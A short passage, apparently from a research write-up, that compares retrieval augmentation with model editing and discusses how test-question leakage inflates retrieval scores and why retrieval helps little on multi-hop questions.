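Retrieval scored 96% partly because its store contains the exact test questions. Reworded questions are a better test, and retrieval still led by 23 points on those, though its accuracy on older ones fell as the store filled with similar entries. Adding retrieval to a heavily edited model might also help less than these figures suggest, given how Anand's edited models handled conflicting documents.

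Retrieval helped little with multi-hop questions, because such a question doesn't name the subject that links its two facts. The retriever fetched both facts for only 10% of these questions. Even when the model had both, it answered hardly better than with the first fact alone.
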